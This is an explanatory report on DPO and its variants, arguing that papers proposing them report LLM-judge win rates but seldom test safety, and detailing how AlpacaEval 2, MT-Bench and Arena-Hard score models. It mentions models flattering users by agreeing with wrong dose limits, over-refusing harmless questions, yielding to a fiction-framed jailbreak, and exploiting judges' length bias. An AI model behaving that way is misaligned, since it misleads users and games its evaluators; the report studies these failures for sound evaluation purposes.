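# Safety properties that papers proposing variants of direct preference optimization do not measure

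## What DPO and its variants train, and what counts as a safety property

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts a language model, after its initial training on text, to give the kind of answer people prefer. The method uses comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the dominant method for this stage of training. Researchers have since proposed many DPO variants, which still train directly on preference data but change the loss (the quantity that training drives down), the reference model or the weighting of pairs. The papers proposing these variants mostly report how well a judge likes the resulting answers, and most do little to test whether the resulting model is safe.

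### Preference pairs and the older route

DPO trains on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two answers, one marked as chosen ($y_w$, for "winning") and one as rejected ($y_l$, for "losing"). A person or another model can do the marking, which records which answer was preferred but not why.

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. RLHF then adds two steps. In the first, developers fit a reward model, which gives any answer a single number $r(x,y)$ for quality. The fitting rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

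$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change any prediction.

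Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, normally the SFT model it started from. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities that the two models give to answers have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and an unpenalized model may collapse onto a few high-reward answers. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*,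 add that such answers can score highly without being useful. They also count the cost of the whole procedure: it keeps four models in memory and depends on sensitive settings.

### The DPO loss

The objective above has an exact solution. The best possible model gives each answer the probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

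Here $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which makes it far too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula looks only at their difference, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

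$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)} \left[ \log \sigma \left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right) \right]$$

The first fraction compares the probability of the chosen answer under the model in training with its probability under the reference model. Its logarithm is positive if the answer has become more likely. The second fraction does the same for the rejected answer. Subtracting the second logarithm from the first gives a gap, which $\beta$ scales and $\sigma$ converts into the probability that the chosen answer is preferred. The negative logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is high, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the dataset. Training therefore widens this gap.

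At the start of training, the two models are identical, so the gap is zero and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.63 if the chosen answer's probability doubles and the rejected answer's halves. It falls to the same value if the chosen answer's probability halves and the rejected answer's drops to an eighth of its starting value. The loss can therefore fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely and probability moves to answers outside the pair, which is called likelihood displacement.

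Each DPO training step pushes up the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one, though either may individually rise or fall. The step gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

The scaled log-ratio in DPO is itself a reward, expressed through the language model's own probabilities. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore calls it a common misunderstanding that DPO does away with the reward model. DPO differs from RLHF in which answers get a score. In RLHF, the model generates new answers throughout training and the reward model scores each one. Standard DPO generates no answers during training, and its loss depends only on the two answers in each pair, which often came from an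 earlier or different model.

### What the variants change

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the variants by four aspects of DPO: the data strategy, the learning framework, the constraint that keeps the model close to its reference, and properties of the trained model such as a bias towards longer responses. Four variants recur in the comparisons. Their losses are shorter to write with the abbreviation $h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. In this notation, DPO's loss for a single pair is $-\log \sigma\big(\beta h(y_w) - \beta h(y_l)\big)$.

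**IPO** (identity preference optimization), due to Azar and colleagues, sets a limit. DPO's loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes, and with no separate reward model to restrain it, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts, DPO can push a model towards giving one answer with certainty. IPO gives the gap a target instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

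IPO penalizes overshooting its fixed target as much as falling short of it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces the difference between IPO and DPO to DPO's assumptions: DPO drops the separate reward model but still uses Bradley-Terry to turn comparisons into a score for each answer, a step that Azar and colleagues' framework avoids. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that, because the target is fixed, a model can reach zero IPO loss and still assign the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one if the reference model favours the rejected answer strongly enough.

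**KTO**, by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, does without pairs. Each training example is one answer with a label, desirable or undesirable, and the loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(h(y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - h(y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

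The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the model has moved from its starting point, so an answer counts as a gain only if it has moved more than average. This form comes from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad examples count, and $\lambda_y$ stands for whichever applies. Ethayarajh and colleagues set both weights to 1 by default, but suggest that giving bad examples more weight may work better for tasks such as preventing toxicity.

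**ORPO** merges preference training with SFT. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model (350 million parameters) on chosen answers only and watched the probability of the rejected answers rise as well, because nothing in ordinary SFT pushes them down. They added a term that does:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

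$P(y)$ is computed from the answer's average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word). ORPO needs no reference model and no separate SFT stage.

**SimPO** also drops the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, looked at training pairs that a DPO model had ranked correctly by its own implicit reward. In almost half of them the rejected answer still had the higher average log-probability, the quantity that roughly governs what a model writes. Their loss works on that quantity directly:

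$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)} \left[ \log \sigma \left( \frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma \right) \right]$$

Dividing by $|y|$, the number of tokens in the answer, keeps length from distorting the comparison. The margin $\gamma$ requires the chosen answer's score to exceed the rejected answer's by a set amount; Meng and colleagues recommend values between 0.5 and 1.5. Training without a reference model took about 20% less time and about 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation, but it also removed the explicit check on drift. Meng and colleagues measured little drift, which they attribute partly to a small learning rate and varied data, but they concede that in principle a SimPO model could reach a low loss and still degenerate.

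These losses, including DPO's, contain probabilities, weights and a label, but no term for truth, harm or refusal. Whatever a model learns about safety at this stage therefore has to come from the examples and from whoever labelled them.

### DPO next to reinforcement learning

Developers have trained widely used models with DPO and its variants. Lambert's examples include Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron-4 340B. In his reading of the comparisons, reinforcement learning performs slightly better, but leading developers still use DPO-style methods extensively because they are simple and because the data often matter more than the algorithm. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that RLHF can outperform DPO when developers tune PPO properly. It also describes iterative DPO, an online version of the method, as a middle course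 between the two.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, learn mainly by reinforcement learning, and Lambert expects them to bring investment back to reinforcement learning for preference training too. *MR-Align* (2025), however, applies a DPO variant, KTO, to reasoning models to make them more factual. Theoretical work on the variants also continued into 2026, when *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* used IPO to study how the choice of answers to compare affects the final model, including when deployment and training reinforce each other.

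### The usual experiment

A paper proposing a variant typically trains a modest open model on a public preference dataset and compares the result with DPO and a few competing methods. SimPO is a typical example, and it encourages others to adopt the same settings. It used Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B (7 and 8 billion parameters), each under two conditions. In the "Base" condition, it gave the raw model SFT on UltraChat-200k, a public set of conversations, then trained it on the preference dataset UltraFeedback. In the "Instruct" condition, it started with a version already tuned by the model's developer, had that model write five new answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used a separate ranking model, PairRM, to score them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, without any human comparison of those answers.

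From each starting point, they trained models with SimPO and eight other methods, including DPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO. They made one pass through the data and tuned the settings for each method. They then tested the models mainly on AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), Arena-Hard (500) and MT-Bench (80), where an LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare or grade answers, scores the responses. The strongest SimPO model started from Gemma-2-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, and was trained on pairs labeled by a stronger reward model.

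The two most common training datasets are Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (Anthropic-HH) and UltraFeedback. Anthropic-HH contains 170,000 conversations between a person and an automated assistant, each ending in two candidate replies and a label for the one a human preferred. Avoiding harm is one of its two aims. Rafailov and colleagues used it for the original DPO experiments, and Ethayarajh and colleagues combined it with two other collections. Hong and colleagues trained on both Anthropic-HH and a "binarized" version of UltraFeedback, which has one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt. Meng and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that UltraFeedback is mainly about helpfulness and that SimPO does not explicitly consider safety or honesty.

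### Four safety properties

In this report, a safety property is a feature of a model's behaviour whose failure can cause harm even when users like the answers. A preference score (any score for how well answers are liked) has a fair chance of detecting failures such as rambling or poor organisation, because readers notice them and mark the answer down. It can miss a safety failure, because the person rating the answer may not notice the failure or may have asked for that behaviour.

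Suppose a user asks a model, "How much paracetamol can I take in a day?" The model replies in a friendly, well-organised paragraph with the usual daily maximum for a healthy adult, and an LLM judge prefers this reply to a rival model's. The model deserves its score, but it could still fail in four different ways.

The model may behave badly out of distribution, that is, on prompts or answers that differ in kind from those in its training data. For example, if the training pairs covered only adults asking about themselves, a parent who asks the same question about a toddler might get the figure for an adult, stated just as confidently. Because the parent doesn't know the right figure, they may be satisfied with the answer.

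Robustness concerns whether good behaviour survives interference. The model might refuse to say how much of a drug would kill someone, then give the amount when the user asks for it as part of a scene in a crime novel. The user who disguised the request will rate that answer highly. The attack success rate, the share of adversarial harmful prompts that the model answers harmfully, measures this kind of failure. Interference can also happen during training, when preference pairs have the wrong answer marked as chosen, or afterwards, when a company fine-tunes the model on its own customer conversations and makes it less cautious.

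Refusal calibration means refusing harmful requests, even undisguised ones, while answering harmless ones. For example, a user might say openly that they want to hurt themselves and ask what dose would do it. A model that gives a number is responsive but dangerous. The opposite error is over-refusal, where the model refuses the original, harmless question because it resembles a question about overdoses. A judge may still rate that refusal well if it is courteous and recommends a pharmacist. Any measure has to cover both kinds of request, since a model that refuses everything makes no mistakes on the harmful ones.

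A model is honest when it asserts what its own internal evidence supports, even if that evidence is wrong. If training has left it with a mistaken figure for the daily dose limit, reporting that figure is honest. Confidently stating a figure without a firm basis is dishonest, even if the guess turns out to be right. So is agreeing with a user who suggests a higher limit than the one the model's internal evidence supports. People tend to enjoy being agreed with, and a rater who does not know the correct dose has little reason to mark such an answer down.

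## What papers proposing DPO variants report

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) examined 19 academic papers on post-training, which covers both SFT and preference training. It counted how many evaluated a new training method only by pairwise preferences, from any kind of judge, and how many used only LLM judges. Of the eight papers from 2023, four relied only on pairwise preferences and three only on LLM judges. Of the ten from 2024, eight relied only on pairwise preferences and seven only on LLM judges. The one paper from 2022 did neither.

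### Recounting the preference methods

These percentages come from a small, non-random sample. Feuer and colleagues coded the methods they refer to elsewhere in their paper, and because the 2024 share is based on ten papers, recoding one would change it by ten percentage points. Some entries also have little to do with DPO. For example, WildChat is a collection of conversations used for SFT, and Mixture-of-Agents combines the answers of several models.

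The survey also lists the original DPO paper, which relied on neither kind of evidence alone. Apart from that paper, eight of the 19 propose a new way of training on preferences. They include IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO, although the survey files ORPO under SFT. The others are WPO, which changes the weight of each pair; Curry-DPO, which presents the pairs in a planned order; DR-DPO, which aims to make DPO robust to unreliable data; and SPPO, in which a model learns from comparisons among its own answers. Counting these eight separately gives somewhat lower figures than the survey's headline:

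| Papers | Number | Only pairwise preferences | Only LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers from 2023 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| All papers from 2024 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| New preference methods apart from DPO, both years | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| New preference methods, 2024 only | 7 | 5 | 4 |

The four papers that relied only on LLM judges are KTO, SimPO, WPO and Curry-DPO. The wider category includes these four and DR-DPO. The three 2024 papers outside this group all relied only on LLM judges, which raised the overall figure for that year.

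The survey measures papers' dependence on preference scores but doesn't record whether they tested for safety. A paper falls outside both categories if it reports any other kind of result, such as a score on a school mathematics test. The papers proposing the three variants outside both categories (IPO, ORPO and SPPO) may therefore have measured none of the four safety properties.

### What the SimPO appendix adds

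Meng and colleagues based their case for SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, but in an appendix they also tested every model on six tasks from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face. Four of the tasks cover general knowledge (MMLU), science questions (ARC) and common sense (HellaSwag and Winograd). GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. They also entered their best model in Chatbot Arena, which measures preference too, but through the votes of real users choosing between anonymous answers. By September 2024 it ranked first there among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

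The appendix reports declines in some benchmark scores that the main results don't show. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, every method had a higher win rate than the SFT model it started from, in all four training conditions. On GSM8K, almost every method except ORPO lowered the score in at least one condition. Knowledge scores also fell slightly, while science and common-sense scores generally rose.

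Meng and colleagues offer several explanations for the lower mathematics scores, including the choice of training data and differences between the chat formats used in training and testing. Another is likelihood displacement, which matters in mathematics because one wrong token can make a correct solution incorrect. They suspect that ORPO avoided the drop because its loss function includes an SFT term, which keeps raising the probability of the chosen answer.

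One leading variant was tested on six tasks in addition to being scored on preferences, and the results showed a regression. Its safety was not tested in the same way. None of the six tasks includes harmful requests or attempts to trick the model into complying with them, and none checks whether the model refuses harmless requests.

### Two papers from 2026

The experiments in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) include all three of the main benchmarks that SimPO used two years earlier. The paper's method adapts a technique for finding solutions where small changes to the model barely affect the loss.

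Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, give a fuller picture of how a recent paper makes its case. Their starting point is that DPO learns less from a pair as the gap between its two answers grows. If $m$ is the gap, the pair's weight in a training step is $\sigma(-\beta m)$. The weight is 0.5 at the start of training, when the gap is zero, and falls to 0.12 when $\beta m$ reaches 2. LSC-DPO keeps the weight from fading by changing $\beta$ as training proceeds:

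$$\beta_{k+1} = \beta_k \exp\!\big(-\eta\,(\beta_k m_k - z^*)\big)$$

Here $m_k$ is the average gap in the current batch of pairs, $z^*$ is the target for $\beta m_k$, and $\eta$ sets how fast $\beta$ adjusts. $\beta$ falls when $\beta m_k$ is above the target and rises when it is below. If the average gap stays at $m$, $\beta$ settles at $z^*/m$. Qu and colleagues used a target of 0.4 in one set of experiments. With that target, $\beta$ would settle at 0.01 for an average gap of 40 and at 0.005 for a gap of 80.

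$\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, so a method that lowers $\beta$ as the gap widens weakens that penalty during training. This may be harmless, but a safety test could catch any side effects.

The main results are preference scores. After SFT on UltraChat-200k and preference training on UltraFeedback, LSC-DPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for judges' tendency to favour longer answers. The win rate was 22.7% against DPO's 19.2% with Llama-3-8B, and 22.1% against 17.2% with Qwen3-8B. On MT-Bench, which is scored from 1 to 10, the gains over DPO were 0.3 and 0.2 points. Qu and colleagues call these "standard alignment benchmarks" and put tests of general capability in an appendix.

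The LSC-DPO experiments come closer to a safety test than the SimPO experiments did. They separately used two parts of Anthropic-HH, one with ordinary requests for help and the other with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. GPT-4 compared the answers, and LSC-DPO won about 79% of the comparisons on the harmful prompts and between 82% and 87% on the ordinary ones. It beat DPO and two other methods that adjust $\beta$.

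A win rate on harmful prompts is still a preference score. If two models both explain how to break into a neighbour's house and one adds that burglary is illegal, a judge may well prefer the answer with the warning. That counts as a win even though both answers would help a burglar. Comparing two polite refusals can also produce a winner and a loser. A win rate of 79% is therefore compatible with many different rates of harmful answers and can't replace an attack success rate.

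The harmful prompts came from the same collection as the training pairs, so success on them is weak evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar kinds of request. LSC-DPO's headline scores come from models trained on UltraFeedback and tested, in the main experiments, only on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. Those scores do not measure how often a model complies with harmful requests.

These two papers show that the benchmarks SimPO relied on in 2024 were still a normal basis for claiming an improvement in 2026, but they are too few to establish how common this pattern was.

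### Preference scores also choose the settings

Win rates influence a variant before its authors compare it with anything, because they help to decide which version of the method is worth reporting. The choice of $\beta$ shows how much is at stake. Qu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO at five values of $\beta$ and measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2:

| $\beta$ | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
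|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO win rate (%) | 19.2 | 10.4 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 6.6 |

DPO with the largest β did not improve on the SFT model's score of 6.8%. The smallest β, which restrains drift the least, gave by far the best result and became the reference setting.

Meng and colleagues saw a similar pattern with one of their Mistral models. A smaller $\beta$ could raise the win rate even though the model moved further from its reference. They suggest that staying close to a weak reference model may not be worthwhile, but report that a large $\beta$ worked better in some other conditions.

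That reasoning is sensible for answer quality, but there may be other reasons to stay close to the reference model. If researchers start from a finished chat model that its developer has already taught to refuse dangerous requests, drift could weaken those refusals. Someone who tunes $\beta$ by win rate alone could choose the setting that weakens refusals most and see no sign of it. Neither paper tests whether this happens.

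### What the authors concede

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that SimPO does not explicitly consider safety or honesty, both of which they describe as crucial for real-world use. They propose that later researchers build safety and honesty constraints into the method, train on larger preference datasets and use benchmarks that put more emphasis on safety.

"SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" reports that preference training consistently improved scores on TruthfulQA, in some cases by more than 10 points, and that SimPO did well compared with the other methods. The paper describes the result as surprising and suggests that UltraFeedback probably contains examples that reward truthfulness. It also takes the result as a sign of SimPO's "potential for safety alignment". Even if that explanation is right, the inference to safety is weak, because a model can learn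 to stop repeating popular myths and still give accurate instructions for making a poison.

Qu and colleagues list technical limitations. They lack a full theory of which target works best, and their method still depends partly on the starting value of $\beta$. They mention safety in their ethics statement, where they acknowledge that someone could use LSC-DPO to train a model towards undesirable preferences and state that the method does not change this risk relative to DPO.

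DPO and LSC-DPO both accept any preference labels. But LSC-DPO is meant to make a model learn more from its preference pairs, and it might do the same when the pairs reward harmful answers. A simple check would be to train with both methods on deliberately bad pairs and compare the results, but the main experiments don't include this comparison.

### Reasons for the practice

Authors most openly cite comparability as their reason for choosing benchmarks. Meng and colleagues chose their three benchmarks partly because other researchers widely used them, and hoped that shared settings would make comparisons fairer. Researchers can compare a new variant's AlpacaEval 2 score directly with those of earlier variants, but they have no such scores for an unfamiliar safety test.

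Shared benchmarks have delivered less comparability than this suggests. Both Meng and colleagues and Qu and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B, trained it on UltraChat-200k and UltraFeedback, and reported length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Their results for the same methods differ considerably:

| Method | SimPO paper, 2024 (%) | LSC-DPO paper, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.2 | 6.8 |
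| DPO | 18.2 | 19.2 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 16.9 |
| ORPO | 12.2 | 6.4 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 19.7 |

SimPO's lead over DPO shrinks from 3.8 points to 0.5, and with Qwen3-8B, SimPO scores slightly lower than DPO. The 3.3-point drop is nearly as large as LSC-DPO's 3.5-point lead over DPO on Llama-3-8B.

Differences in tuning could explain much of this. Meng and colleagues found that the best learning rate varied between methods and greatly affected the scores, and they suspected that earlier papers had often tuned their baselines too little. After careful tuning, many of the variants they tested had no advantage over ordinary DPO. Authors therefore have good reason to rerun the older methods themselves, and they can then test the resulting models for safety as well.

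Researchers often publish their finished models, so testing those models on a safety benchmark that is new to this literature may not require training them again. Feuer and colleagues used public copies wherever they could. Someone willing to do the work can therefore compile a table of results for earlier models fairly quickly.

Cost is another plausible reason. An academic group that has paid for dozens of training runs may not want to pay for more evaluation, and LLM judges are cheaper than human raters. But LLM judges cost more than other automatic tests, and Feuer and colleagues say that benchmarks that use them contain so few questions because each judgement is expensive. Many safety benchmarks have fixed correct answers and need no paid judge.

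One experiment compared six models, three with SFT only and three with DPO added, on safety, knowledge, instruction following and Arena-Hard. The researchers who ran it estimate that the comparison took at most about 225 hours on an A100, a graphics processor common in AI research, and $90 in fees for commercial models. Even if a typical project cost twice as much, a group able to train several 8-billion-parameter models could probably afford it. Expert red-teaming, in which people manually try to make a model behave unsafely, would cost far more, so expense is a better excuse for omitting it.

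A more principled defence is that a loss function should be judged on the objective it optimises. If the preference pairs contain little information about safety, the data is at fault, and a better loss can be an advance without making any model safer. Other researchers can then supply safer data. Qu and colleagues cite separate work that applies preference training to safety, toxicity and factual accuracy, including *Safe RLHF* by Dai and colleagues.

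Win rates measure how a model behaves when it writes its own answers to new prompts, not only how well it meets the training objective. The most direct measure of success at that objective is the share of unseen preference pairs that the trained model ranks correctly. When Meng and colleagues raised SimPO's margin $\gamma$, this share kept rising, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then fell. Authors who report win rates have already accepted that a model's behaviour on new prompts matters, and refusing a dangerous request is behaviour of the same kind.

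Relying on win rates is defensible only if authors claim no more than they measured. Feuer and colleagues found that the abstracts of papers relying mainly on preference benchmarks promised better reasoning, more accurate responses and less harm. They recommend that reviewers require general tests of alignment to support such broad claims. Under that rule, a paper could still introduce a new loss with only win rates as evidence if it claimed only that judges preferred the answers.

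## How win rates and reward-model scores are computed

To compute a win rate, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use an LLM judge to compare each of the tested model's answers with a baseline model's answer. On MT-Bench, the judge grades each answer individually.

### AlpacaEval 2

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 single-message instructions, chosen to represent what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford. The baseline model and the judge are both versions of GPT-4 Turbo. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the judge sees the instruction and the two answers in random order, then outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities over all the instructions.

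If there were only three instructions and the judge gave the tested model probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0, the win rate would be their average, 40%, even though the judge favoured the model only once. A model that the judge finds indistinguishable from the baseline scores 50%.

A win rate is hard to interpret without its baseline. LSC-DPO's win rates of 22.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and 79% on the harmful prompts from Anthropic-HH aren't directly comparable because their baselines differ. AlpacaEval 2 compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, while on Anthropic-HH, Qu and colleagues compared its answers with the replies marked as chosen in the dataset.

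The result also depends on the tested model's sampling settings, because models generate text partly at random. *RainbowPO* (2024), a framework that combines improvements from several DPO variants, uses the same settings for every model it compares. It also reports that the original AlpacaEval's developers validated it against 20,000 human annotations.

### Length control

The original AlpacaEval favoured long answers so strongly that a model could raise its win rate just by writing more. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

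Their remedy is a logistic regression, a formula fitted to the judge's past decisions that predicts the chance of a win:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The subscripts $m$ and $b$ stand for the tested model and the baseline. The model term is how much better or worse the tested model is overall. In the length term, $\ell_m - \ell_b$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the judge's decisions about this model. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others, where $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$.

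$\tanh$ levels off, so extra length adds less and less to the length term. If an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has a length term of 0.5, an answer two standard deviations longer has a length term of only 0.63.

Dubois and colleagues compute the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over the instructions. Suppose a model has a model term of 0.1, a length term of 0.5 and an instruction term of zero on every instruction. The terms add up to 0.6, which gives a raw win rate of about 65%. Without the length term, the sum is 0.1 and the length-controlled win rate is about 52%, so most of the model's apparent lead came from longer answers.

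Dubois and colleagues estimate instruction difficulty from all the models on the leaderboard together, then fit the other terms separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the older scores.

Length control narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's scores in the verbosity test to 41.9% to 51.6%. It also changed the rankings of some preference-trained models. For example, a Mistral model trained with KTO fell from 33.2% to 29.7% and dropped eight places on the leaderboard. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were little more than half as long, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

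The adjusted ranking also matched Chatbot Arena's more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94 across 38 models, though the evidence for that improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07). The leaderboard ranges from weak early chatbots to GPT-4 Turbo, so a high correlation is weak evidence that the benchmark can rank two variants of DPO trained on the same data.

The adjustment estimates which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. Length and quality are sometimes hard to separate. One set of instructions for changing a tyre may be longer than another because it includes a step the other leaves out. If a model's longer answers tend to win for reasons like this, the regression can attribute to length a gain that came from content.

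Dubois and colleagues note that other biases remain, such as judges' preference for lists and for their own outputs, and suggest adding terms for them to the regression. In a small test of self-preference, Mistral Large's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus, and 45.5% with Mistral Large itself. All three judges still ranked the five models in the test in the same order.

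Length control can also create new ways to inflate the score. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4 answers and cut most of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that compared well with the baseline's answers and were about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the regression attributed the losses to length and raised it to 25.9%. They therefore limited how much the length term could explain, which lowered the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

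### MT-Bench

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. Each question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks the model to rewrite the post with every sentence starting with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each of a model's 160 answers from 1 to 10, and the final score is the average.

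Grading answers one at a time takes less work than comparing pairs because it needs no baseline, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues warn that it may miss subtle differences between models. They also expect these grades to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge changes.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" compared GPT-4's grades with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 and the human voters agreed on the better answer to first-turn questions 85% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, agreement falls to 60% between GPT-4 and people and 63% among people.

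GPT-4 was a much weaker judge of mathematics. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues gave it pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When they had it solve each problem separately and then showed it that solution before it judged, the number fell to 3.

Meng and colleagues remarked in the SimPO paper that MT-Bench separates methods poorly, and the LSC-DPO results show the same problem. Of the 11 preference-training methods that Qu and colleagues tried on Llama-3-8B, six scored 6.8 or 6.9 on MT-Bench, but their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 16.6% to 22.7%.

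### Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard is a set of 500 mostly technical prompts meant to be hard enough to show differences between strong models. To build it, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena. They removed duplicates, longer conversations and non-English prompts, then grouped the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and a need for technical accuracy. Li and colleagues discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics that averaged below five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 topics.

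The baseline is GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The judge, originally GPT-4 Turbo, first writes its own solution, then rates its preference between the two answers on a five-point scale. It judges every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because LLM judges tend to favour answers in one position. Li and colleagues combine the 1,000 judgements with the Bradley-Terry model and convert the result into a win rate.

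One measure of how well a benchmark separates models is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. Among 20 leading models, Arena-Hard separated 87% of pairs, AlpacaEval 2 separated 83% and MT-Bench only 23%. Variants of DPO trained from the same starting point are usually much more alike than those 20 models, so all three benchmarks probably separate them less well.

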